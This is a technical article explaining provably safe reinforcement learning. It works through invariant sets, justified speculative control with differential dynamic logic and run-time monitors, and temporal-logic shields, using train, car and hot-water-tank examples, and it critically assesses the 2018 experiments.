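# Provably safe reinforcement learning: justified speculative control compared with shields, backup controllers and policy verification

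## What does it mean for a learning controller to be provably safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing how much reward they bring. The method has taught robots a wide range of complex skills, but an ordinary agent comes with no assurance that it will avoid a crash, either while it learns or afterwards. Provably safe reinforcement learning adds a mathematical proof that a specified bad event, such as a crash, will not happen as long as certain stated assumptions hold, however little the agent has learned so far.

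The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (for a train, say, its position and speed), a set of actions (brake, accelerate), a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by searching for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], usually without knowing the transition function.

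An agent in that position has to explore. It can't find out whether an action is good or bad without taking it, and where outcomes are random it must take the action many times to estimate the average outcome reliably. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that an ordinary agent typically takes undesired actions repeatedly before it learns a good policy.

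Random exploration is harmless in a video game, but on a physical machine it causes wear and sometimes wreckage. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot designed to survive random exploration, with large motors for its size and joints that cannot collide with each other, yet it still wore holes in its own feet while learning. Training in a simulator helps a lot, but policies can come to exploit the simulator's inaccuracies instead of learning something that works on the real machine, as happened in early experiments with this robot. Adding a recovery controller is not enough by itself either. In the simulated robot trials of *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller that was too weak led to roughly three times as many falls during training as PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

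### A train that must stop in time

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A train at position x and speed v must not pass a point e further down the track. At each decision the controller either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and up to T seconds may go by before it can decide again. The values used here are B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s.

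A braking train needs v²/2B metres to stop. At 10 m/s that is 100/10 = 10 m. Accelerating first costs more than one might guess, because the train covers ground while it speeds up and then has to brake from a higher speed. The distance required is

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B = 10 + 1 + 14.4 = 25.4 m.

So at 10 m/s the position of the train relative to e decides which actions are open to it:

| Distance left | Brake now | Accelerate for 1 s, then brake |
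|---|---|---|
| 30 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 20 m | stops in time | overruns by 5.4 m |
| 8 m | overruns by 2 m | overruns by 17.4 m |

With 20 m left, the state is safe but accelerating is unsafe. An agent that accelerates for the next second travels 11 m without incident and may even collect a reward for speed. But it is then moving at 12 m/s and needs 14.4 m to stop, with only 9 m left.

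The bottom row is worse because the train can no longer avoid an overrun. It has 8 m left and has not passed e, so it has broken no rule yet. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) starts from this general difficulty with safety in moving systems, which is that satisfying a constraint now does not ensure that one can satisfy it later. A check of only whether the present state is acceptable will let the train continue until it is too late to stop before e.

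### Safety properties and invariant sets

"Never pass e" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the formal definition, which was written for concurrent programs and treats a run of the system as an infinite sequence of states. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it, so any violation occurs at an identifiable moment.

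A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as the train reaching the platform. No finite stretch of a run can violate a liveness property, since the good thing may still happen later. A train that never moves satisfies every safety property in this example, so a safety proof alone is not evidence that the controller is useful.

A safe state, then, is a state in which the safety property has not been violated. As the train with 8 m left shows, being in a safe state is not enough. What one wants is an invariant set: a set of safe states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. (Control theorists call this control invariance. They speak of forward invariance when the policy is fixed and the system stays inside the set under that one policy.)

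A system stays safe permanently if it starts inside an invariant set of safe states and the controller only takes actions that keep it there. The proof is by induction. At step 0, the state is in the set by assumption. If the state is in the set at step k, some action keeps it there, and the controller takes such an action, so the state is also in the set at step k + 1. Checking a single step for every state in the set is therefore enough to prove safety for an unlimited number of steps.

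For the train, the invariant set contains all the states with x + v²/2B ≤ e, meaning that enough track remains to stop. Three things need checking:

- Any state in the set is safe, because v²/2B is never negative and so x ≤ e.
- Braking keeps the train in the set. As the train brakes, x grows at rate v while v²/2B shrinks at rate v, so the sum does not change. With 20 m left at 10 m/s the margin is 20 − 10 = 10 m; after one second of braking the train has 12.5 m left and needs 2.5 m, and the margin is still 10 m.
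- Accelerating keeps the train in the set if the longer distance computed above (25.4 m at 10 m/s) is available. That distance assumes the full T seconds of acceleration, so it also covers a controller that gets to decide sooner.

The argument doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. It holds even if the agent chooses among the permitted actions at random or its policy changes between steps. Invariant sets can therefore protect an agent during training, when its policy is still poor.

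The invariant set is often hard to find. The train has two state variables and a formula that can be derived on paper. Most machines have more variables and no such formula. A standard way to compute the largest invariant set uses a grid over all states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables make 10,000 cells and ten make 10²⁰. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents tasks with up to ten state dimensions as a range where earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical.

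In practice, methods use a set smaller than the largest invariant set, along with conservative checks. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, the check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. This can make the controller more cautious than necessary, so a train might brake at 30 m when it could have safely accelerated.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard

Many methods called "safe reinforcement learning" don't prove anything like the above. Krasowski and colleagues sort them by the strength of their assurance, which varies widely.

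Soft constraints put safety into the objective. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. A more principled version is the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost, E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d, where c measures violations and d is the limit. Neither version needs a model of the system, because the agent learns what is dangerous from experience, but in the train example that experience consists of passing e. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the common algorithms of this type generally don't guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning. Yun and colleagues add that the resulting policies have no formal guarantee in deployment either.

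A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation, provided the assumptions hold. Mestres and colleagues write it, for a run of T + 1 steps and a set C of safe states, as

P(s₀ ∈ C and s₁ ∈ C and … and s_T ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The whole run has to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, which is not the same as a limit on expected cost. Let each unsafe step cost 1. A policy that goes wrong in one run out of 1,000, but then spends 100 steps in unsafe territory, has an expected cost of 0.1. A policy that goes wrong in one run out of ten, for a single step, has the same expected cost and is a hundred times more likely to have an accident. (One can get from cost to probability by setting the budget as low as δ itself, since the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them. This would rule out the first policy for δ = 0.01, although it easily meets the probabilistic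 requirement.)

The meaning of a crash probability depends on whether it applies to each run or to all of training. A 1% chance of a crash per run may be tolerable for a single demonstration, but over 100 independent runs it becomes a 63% chance of at least one crash, and training can take many more runs than that.

The method of Mestres and colleagues does address training, but their theorem adds a second layer of probability. If each policy update is allowed a failure probability of δ̄, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, no intermediate policy over K updates exceeds the constraint by more than a margin due to bias and sampling error in the estimates. With δ̄ at one in a million, there is at most a 1% chance that the bound fails at some point in 10,000 updates. Halving the permitted sampling error takes four times as many trial runs per update. The team trained controllers for a humanoid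 robot and a small drone this way, but acknowledges that its practical version does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation can occur if the stated assumptions hold. The train's invariant set gives one. The proof has to cover every possible transition, however unlikely, so it needs bounds on disturbances, such as a maximum gust speed or a minimum braking force. If the noise can only be described by a bell curve with no upper limit, the proof can only bound the probability of a violation.

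A stronger safety guarantee isn't necessarily better. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or aircraft attitude limits, and soft constraints for exploration in simulation or for limits that express a preference. That seems right, as long as nobody presents a soft constraint as a proof of safety.

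### Safe while learning, or safe once learned

Safety guarantees also differ in whether they cover the actions taken during learning, the final controller, or both. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, point out that most approaches to reinforcement learning provide neither guarantee.

If a train controller learns in a simulator, a proof that the finished policy never lets the train pass e guarantees safety only in operation. Training had no such protection, but needed none because the train was simulated. If engineers later let the policy keep learning on real track, the first update produces a different policy, to which the old proof does not apply. An agent may also train safely because a separate component blocks its unsafe actions, in which case the proof covers the agent together with that component. If engineers remove the component after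 training, the policy may act unsafely, since it may never have had to learn which actions are unsafe.

Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation, and they exclude methods that only verify the learned policy from their survey. That boundary is sensible for a survey of learning on physical machines, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss verification of finished policies when training happens entirely in simulation.

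### Four questions for any method

Two methods can both come with a theorem and still support quite different claims. Four questions bring out most of the difference.

- *What does the proof establish?* It may be a hard guarantee, or a bound on probability per step, per run or over all of training. It also concerns one particular property. A proof that the train stops before e has no bearing on whether its doors are shut.
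- *For which period?* Training, operation or both, and for an unlimited time or only up to some horizon. Shields, which block or replace unsafe actions, aim at both phases: *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a framework that assures correctness during learning and execution, however slowly the learning converges.
- *On what model?* Every hard guarantee rests on a safety model, a simplified description of the system and its surroundings. The model can be much cruder than reality, but it has to allow everything relevant that the real system can do. Krasowski and colleagues are blunt that without such a model provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable. The sensors belong under this heading too, since a train that misjudges its position by 10 m can apply the right rule and still overrun.
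- *What happens when the model is wrong?* Suppose wet rails cut the train's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². With exactly 25.4 m left at 10 m/s, the rule permits acceleration. A second later the train is moving at 12 m/s with 14.4 m to go, and it now needs 18 m to stop. The proof contains no error, but it was about a train with better brakes.

Methods differ most on the last question, and many don't answer it explicitly. Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control (JSC) does. Under JSC, the learner may take only actions proven safe while the model fits what it observes, and may try others once the model fails. There is no proof that the learner stays safe after that. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise notes that none of the earlier formal approaches, including JSC, offers formal guarantees once reality departs from the modelling assumptions.

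## How does justified speculative control work, and what does it prove?

Before learning starts in justified speculative control (JSC), an engineer models the machine and its controller, states what must never happen, and produces a computer-checked proof that the controller prevents it. The learner then takes only actions that the proof covers, as long as the model matches the sensor readings. Fulton and Platzer write their proofs in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

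### The formula behind the proof

The safety claim almost always has the same shape:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, then *safe* holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts (*ctrl*) and the physical world responds (*plant*). The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the program inside". dL also has angle brackets, ⟨α⟩φ, which mean that φ holds after at least one run of α. The run-time checks described below depend on them.

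The "every" matters because whether a control choice is safe now depends on the states the system could reach later, as Platzer (2012) stresses in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*. The brackets therefore cover all continuations. They also cover the time between two decisions, since *plant* may stop after any duration up to the limit.

The programs inside the brackets are hybrid programs, and they need only a few constructs:

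| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value e |
| x := * | gives x any real value |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true, otherwise aborts the run |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| x′ = f & Q | lets x follow a differential equation for any duration while Q holds |

A small car model shows how they fit together. The car has position p, speed v and acceleration a, and it approaches a stationary obstacle at position o. This is the train problem again with o in place of e, and it simplifies an example that Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, work through:

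- *init*: A, B and T are positive, v ≥ 0, and o − p > v²/2B
- *ctrl*: a := −B ∪ (?(o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B); a := A)
- *plant*: t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T}
- *safe*: p < o

The controller may always brake, and it may accelerate if the test passes. With the train's values (A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s², T = 1 s) and a speed of 10 m/s, the test requires more than 25.4 m.

To prove the formula, one looks for a loop invariant Inv such that *init* implies Inv, one round of *ctrl; plant* preserves Inv, and Inv implies *safe*. This is the induction argument for invariant sets, written as logic. For the car, Inv is again the condition that enough braking distance remains.

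KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks every step of such a proof against a small core of axioms. It can't find every proof automatically, because the general problem is undecidable, so a person often has to supply the invariant or guide the proof. The result holds for all positive values of A, B and T and for any number of rounds. Researchers still use the toolchain. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car on a single highway lane avoids collisions even if its reaction time and braking force vary within bounds. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the logic to a controller from Autoware, an open-source self-driving system.

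One trap is easy to miss. A failed test aborts the run, and the square brackets cover only runs that get through. A controller whose tests never pass would therefore satisfy the formula trivially, since it never does anything. The proof doesn't show that some action is always available, and someone has to check that separately. (In the car model it's obvious, because braking has no test.)

### Why the verified controller leaves choices open

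*ctrl* is nondeterministic. It lists the safe options in each state but doesn't specify which one to take, so it doesn't determine when the car should accelerate. In slides on the method, Fulton and Platzer describe this as a drawback of verification, which establishes "what is safe" but not "what is useful". In their cruise-control model, for instance, a controller that always increases the distance to the car in front is safe but useless for following that car.

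The openness is an advantage for the proof, because one proof about such a controller, which Prebet and colleagues call a control envelope, covers every concrete controller that stays within it. The options can also form a continuous range. In one of their toy examples, a car at position p > 0 may choose any velocity v with p + Tv > 0, which keeps its position positive until the next decision.

The proof determines which actions are permitted, and reinforcement learning learns which of them earns the most reward. An engineer can give the learner more actions to choose from by proving that a more permissive control envelope is safe.

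The physical side can be nondeterministic too. In the full version of the car model in *Safe AI for CPS*, an unknown disturbance d adds to the acceleration. The result is a hard guarantee because the proof has to work for every d between two bounds, however unlikely. An MDP would give each disturbance a probability, but Fulton and Platzer deliberately ignore the probabilities because a disturbance with a 5% chance may well occur at some point on a long drive.

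### Turning the proof into run-time checks

So far the proof covers only the models *ctrl* and *plant*. The actual controller is a table or a neural network that keeps changing, and the actual world may not behave as *plant* assumes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive checks for whether the actual controller and world comply with the models.

It's not obvious what one should check. Checking *safe* is no good, as Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, points out, because by the time the check fails the system is already unsafe. Checking the invariant is better but still too late, since the proof only covers controllers that start each round inside it. ModelPlex compares two consecutive states instead. Let x stand for the old values of all the variables and x⁺ for the new ones. The question is whether the model could have produced the second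 state from the first:

⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺)

This formula expresses the right condition, but a car can't evaluate it many times per second, because it still contains choices and a differential equation. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it in advance. A choice turns into an "or", a test turns into a condition, and a differential equation turns into its solution after some unknown time. The prover then eliminates the unknowns and discards whatever it can prove outright. The resulting monitor uses only plain arithmetic on measured values.

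Each step produces a formula that implies the previous one, so if the monitor returns true, the transition fits the model. The monitor can still raise false alarms by returning false for a transition that fits.

Mitsch and Platzer show how easy it is to make a mistake when writing the monitor by hand. The program resets the clock with t := 0, which suggests the condition t⁺ = 0. But the clock then runs while the car moves, so the correct condition is 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

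JSC uses two monitors. The **controller monitor** leaves out the motion and checks a proposed action before it reaches the engine or the brakes. For the car it requires

p⁺ = p and v⁺ = v, and either a⁺ = −B, or a⁺ = A with o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The first two equations look odd, but they only require that the controller changes nothing except the acceleration. The **model monitor** covers the whole round and checks what happened after the action. It requires

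0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, v ≥ 0, v⁺ ≥ 0, v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ and p⁺ = p + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2,

where a⁺ is an action that the controller allows in the old state. (Both monitors also require that the obstacle has not moved.) Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and accelerates for one second. The controller monitor permits this, since 30 > 25.4. A second later the model monitor expects a speed of 12 m/s and a position 11 m further on.

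Real sensor readings will never match those equations exactly, which is one reason to include a disturbance in the model. If the acceleration may be off by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the car speeds up at 3 m/s² and brakes at only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car then needs more than 32.6 m before it may accelerate, instead of 25.4 m.

### The algorithm, line by line

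JSC wraps these two checks around an ordinary learning algorithm. Fulton and Platzer treat the learner as a pair of functions, one that chooses an action from a given set and one that updates the learner after each step. The loop runs as follows:

1. Set both the previous and the current state to the starting state, and set the last action to "do nothing". The model monitor returns true for this combination, so the first choice is always a restricted one.
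2. Apply the model monitor to the previous state, the last action and the current state.
3. If it returns true, collect the actions that pass the controller monitor in the current state, and let the learner choose among those.
4. If it returns false, let the learner choose among all actions.
5. Carry out the action, observe the new state, update the learner, and go back to step 2 unless the run has ended.

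Step 4 is the speculation in the method's name. The whole rule fits on one line. At step i, with state sᵢ and last action uᵢ₋₁, the learner may take action u if

CM(u, sᵢ) or not MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ),

where CM is the controller monitor and MM the model monitor. (Anyone implementing this should follow the definition and not the printed listing. The listing never updates the action that it passes to the model monitor, so read literally it would check "do nothing" forever.)

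In step 3 the learner chooses only from the permitted actions, so its choice doesn't need correcting afterwards. Prebet and colleagues compare this with overruling an unsafe choice, using the example of a neural network that assigns a probability to every action. JSC takes the most probable permitted action, whereas the alternative they describe replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback controller's action. Engineers can use JSC's rule both during training and in operation.

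### What Theorem 1 establishes

Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem guarantees that every state the learner visits is safe if two conditions hold. First, the formula init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe must be valid, and the learner must start in a state that satisfies *init*. Second, the environment must be accurately modelled, meaning that whenever *ctrl* permits an action in a state, the environment's actual response is a transition that *plant* allows.

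The proof is an induction over steps:

- The starting state satisfies *init*, and therefore the loop invariant.
- Suppose the current state satisfies the invariant and the last transition fitted the model. The learner then has to pick an action that passes the controller monitor, so *ctrl* permits it.
- Since the environment is accurately modelled, *plant* could have produced the next state. One round of *ctrl; plant* therefore leads from the current state to the next.
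- The safety proof established that such a round preserves the invariant. So the next state satisfies it too, the latest transition fits the model, and the argument repeats.

As in the train example, the argument does not depend on the learning algorithm. In terms of the previous section's four questions, the result is a hard guarantee of one property that holds for an unlimited time, including during training.

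The second condition means that the theorem covers JSC only when JSC is not speculating. In an accurately modelled environment, every transition fits the model, so a model monitor free of false alarms always returns true and step 4 never runs. The model monitor is then redundant, and a learner with only the controller monitor would be just as safe.

This also makes false alarms more of a problem than usual. A false alarm that triggers emergency braking errs on the side of caution. In JSC, a false alarm from the model monitor removes the restriction, so the learner may take an unproven action although nothing is wrong. For the induction to work, the model monitor has to return true whenever the transition fits the model, as well as false whenever it doesn't. Fulton and Platzer state that the full model monitor returns true only if the transition fits, which still allows false alarms, and they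 mention that ModelPlex monitors may be conservative. Mitsch and Platzer guard against rounding errors by making the arithmetic stricter still, which is right for a system that falls back to braking. A team that reused such a monitor in JSC would need to check that its false alarms don't lift the restriction when the model is accurate.

Even a simulator can fail to meet the second condition. Prebet and colleagues worked on a public case study that came with a written specification and a driving simulator, and found that the two were inconsistent. A proof about the specification therefore didn't automatically apply to the simulated cars. The researchers list this gap as an important obstacle to safe neural controllers.

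### Why the finished policy needs a fallback

After training, people usually want to extract the policy and run it by itself. Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to extracted policies, but the extension requires a known-safe fallback policy.

Q-learning, the algorithm in their experiments, shows why this is needed. It keeps a table that estimates the long-term reward for each action in each state, and the extracted policy picks the action with the highest estimate. During training the controller monitor kept the agent from trying unproven actions, so the estimates for those actions never changed from their initial values. Suppose those values are all zero, and the permitted actions in some state have estimates of −3 and −5. The highest estimate in that state then belongs to an action the monitor would have blocked. In states the agent never visited, none of the estimates are informative.

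So the controller monitor has to stay on, and a fallback action is needed when it rejects the policy's choice. For the car, the fallback is to brake. The later review, *Safe AI for CPS*, omits the condition and presents the safety of extracted policies as a direct consequence of the theorem, so the original wording is more reliable.

### What happens once the model is wrong

Three weaknesses follow from the definitions, and the car model is enough to show all of them.

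**The model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened.** Suppose a wet road weakens the car's brakes, as the wet rails weakened the train's, so that they slow the car by 4 m/s² instead of 5. The controller monitor still permits the car to accelerate when it is moving at 10 m/s with 26 m left. One second later, the car is moving at 12 m/s with 15 m left and can no longer stop in time. The model monitor still returns true, because the car accelerated as predicted and has not yet braked. It detects the deviation only after the first second of braking, when the car is moving at 8 m/s instead of the predicted 7.

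At that point the car has 5 m left and JSC lifts all restrictions. The car hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s if the learner keeps braking, or at 9.2 m/s if it accelerates instead.

Mitsch and Platzer's third check, the prediction monitor, is a partial remedy. Before an action takes effect, it tests whether any deviation within a stated bound could push the system out of the invariant before the next decision. With a bound of 1 m/s² on the acceleration, it would have blocked the car from speeding up at 26 m. The check only works if someone can state such a bound, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no method can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far reality may differ from the model. The published JSC algorithm does not include this check.

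**There is no guarantee during speculation**, because step 4 puts no limit on the learner. Speculation may also continue after the physics is back to normal. The full model monitor checks the control decision as well as the physics, so an unproven action makes it return false at the next step, and the learner can again choose any action. The learner becomes restricted again only after it happens to take an action that the verified controller would have allowed.

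Once the car has left the invariant, a transition that fits the model does not put it back inside. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 41 m left and brakes at full force throughout. In the first second it slips 2 m further than the model predicts, and after that it follows the model exactly.

| Time | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Last transition fits the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
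| 0 s | 20 m/s | 41 m | 40 m | (start) |
| 1 s | 15 m/s | 21.5 m | 22.5 m | no |
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 9 m | 10 m | yes |
| 3 s | 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | yes |

After the first second, the model monitor returns true, the learner is restricted again, and the controller monitor allows braking. The car still hits the obstacle, at about 3.2 m/s. Each check was correct, but the induction fails because it requires every transition since the start to fit the model, and one didn't.

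A sensible repair would be to test the invariant itself before treating the car as safe again. The controller monitor printed in *Safe AI for CPS* comes close, since it permits braking only if the braking distance is available. In the situation above, it would reject both braking and acceleration, leaving no action, and by the formal definition the learning process would stop. Engineers could tell from this that the guarantee had lapsed, but stopping the learning process would not make the car safer.

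### Is the speculation justified?

The argument for speculation is that a safety proof gives no reason to restrict a controller when the proof's model doesn't match reality. Fulton and Platzer's slides show a car whose model predicts a safe path when there is actually an obstacle on it. Restricting the car to "proven" actions could then make it crash, and avoiding the obstacle might require an action the proof didn't cover.

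In ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer use the same monitors but do the opposite when a check fails, switching to a verified fail-safe action. This resembles the older Simplex architecture for backup controllers. If the deviation stays within known bounds, the fail-safe action can come with a proof. If it doesn't, they still regard the action as the best available effort.

For most machines, the fail-safe response seems a better default than speculation. A model that is slightly wrong about the brakes still correctly rules out accelerating towards a wall. JSC discards all of that knowledge at once, and its basic version treats a one-centimetre error in position the same way as a collapsed bridge. Speculation makes more sense when the fail-safe action depends on the part of the model that has failed, as when a car on ice would do better to steer than to brake. It also makes more sense in simulation,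 where a bad guess does no harm. Later work tries to avoid choosing between speculation and the fail-safe response by using several models or by refining one model as data arrives.

In a variant called JSCQ, Fulton and Platzer guide the learner while it speculates. They turn the model monitor from a yes-or-no check into a number that measures how far the observed state is from the one the model predicted. While the model fails, the learner tries to make that number small. This is meant to bring the system back to states where the model holds and the safety proof applies again.

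On the wet road, braking produces an error of 1 m/s because the model is wrong about the brakes, while accelerating produces no error. A learner trained only to match the model's predictions would therefore accelerate rather than brake. The construction doesn't ensure that predictable behaviour is safe, although it often is.

### The 2018 experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a follower car adjusts its speed to a leader. The state is the distance between the cars and their relative speed, both on a coarse grid, and the follower can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. They trained one agent with JSC and one with ordinary Q-learning. They then ran each finished policy from every starting state except those from which even full braking would end in a crash. They counted a start as "steady" if the follower neither crashed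 nor lost the leader.

With an accurate model and 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Outcome | JSC | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Steady | 473 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zero, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The JSC agent also never entered an unsafe state during training.

The table's other rows support JSC less than the paper's text suggests. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC encounters significantly fewer fall-behind states, but their table shows more than five times as many for JSC. From 96% of the starting states, the JSC follower stays safe by falling too far behind the car it is supposed to follow. JSC does have more steady states, which they take as a sign that it learns more efficiently. But among the starts that don't end in a crash, about 3% are steady for Q-learning and just under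 4% for JSC. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the absence of crashes, and there is little sign that JSC found a better way to follow.

The baseline, Q-learning, was also weak. It crashed from 10,644 starting states after 1,000 training steps and from 10,492 after 100,000, so a hundred times more training barely reduced crashes. The authors call their experiments preliminary, and the results on learning speed are now mainly of historical interest.

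In a second experiment, the simulator was set to violate the model by moving the cars 2 units closer together than the model allowed, with a probability of 5%. JSC had between 3 and 7 crashing starts, depending on the length of training, while Q-learning had more than 10,500. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so JSC's low number is an empirical result. It is encouraging, but the disturbance was small and rare, and the learner spent most of its time under the ordinary restrictions.

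The last experiment compared JSC with JSCQ, the variant that rewards a return to modelled states. The number of starts that led to a crash fell from 3 with JSC to 2 with JSCQ at a disturbance of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. Fulton and Platzer report one count per setting and no spread over repeated training runs, and even the gap of 7 could easily be chance with counts of this size.

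## How does a shield built from a temporal-logic rule work?

JSC requires someone to write down the machine's equations and guide a proof about them. A shield takes less manual work because a program computes it from a rule and a finite model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues, gives the standard construction and uses a hot-water tank as an example.

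The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent's task is to save energy, but it doesn't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so it has to learn from experience which levels use less energy.

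### Writing the rule

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, X φ that it holds at the next step, and F φ that it holds now or at some later step. With one step per second, two of the tank's requirements are simply G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The wear rule takes more work:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

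If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A fourth formula swaps "open" and "close" to apply the same rule to opening.

All four are safety properties, but the wear rule, unlike "never pass e" in the train example, depends on history. If two tanks have the same water level and valve setting, one valve may be free to move while the other has to wait because it moved a second ago.

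LTL can also express liveness properties, such as F(level > 50), which requires the tank to be more than half full at some point. The original shields do not enforce liveness properties.

### From the rule to a list of allowed actions

The program first translates the rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one observation and one action per step and updates its state. It has an error state, and a run breaks the rule exactly when the automaton enters that state. For the wear rule, the automaton's states record the valve's setting and how many more seconds the valve must keep that setting.

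An engineer supplies the abstraction of the environment, which is also an automaton. It specifies which observations can follow which actions, without giving probabilities. The abstraction must allow every sequence the real system can produce, meaning that none of these sequences may lead it to its error state, but it may also allow sequences that never happen. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) restates the tank example in whole litres, which makes the abstraction easy to write down. In one second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 litre if it is closed.

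Next, the program combines the two automata into a game between the controller and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the rule is never broken, however long the game lasts. For the tank, about a hundred water levels and a few valve histories give a game with 602 states.

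The program solves the game by working backwards, as described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the method's inventors. It starts with the set of states in which the rule is already broken. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the game into that set whatever the controller does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The states outside the final set form the winning region. This takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

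For the risk of overflow, the tank's dangerous states look like this:

| Valve is open and must stay open for | Dangerous levels | Reason at the lowest of these levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more second | 98 and 99 litres | 98 + 2 = 100, an overflow |
| 2 more seconds | 96 to 99 litres | 96 + 2 = 98, dangerous with 1 second to go |

The shield is then a lookup table that allows an action if it keeps the game in the winning region whatever the environment does next. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can reach at most 99 before the valve may close again. Opening it at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with two more seconds to go, which is outside the winning region. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

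The lower limit works the same way. A closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the shield allows closing at 4 litres but not at 3. If the valve is already closed and the level drops to 1 litre, the shield forces it open and keeps it open until the level is back at 4. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent may switch the valve either way once the current setting has lasted three seconds.

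The winning region is an invariant set, like the one for the train, but here the program finds it, so nobody has to guess a formula.

### Before the learner or after it

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. JSC restricts its learner in the same way while the environment matches its model. If the shield acts after, it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

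A shield placed before the learner lets the learning algorithm make the final choice, but the algorithm has to accept a changing list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A shield placed after the learner works with almost any agent, including one with a finished policy that nobody can modify.

The second arrangement needs a way to choose the replacement action. In the original version, the shield uses an arbitrary but fixed safe action. Alternatively, the learner submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves the choice to the user and suggests, for example, braking or the safe action with the highest estimated value. The choice also affects what the agent learns.

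Pranger and Könighofer call these two positions "pre-shield" and "post-shield", but other researchers use the same words for shielding during training and shielding after it.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct. This means that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that every run satisfies the rule provided that the abstraction allows everything the environment can do.

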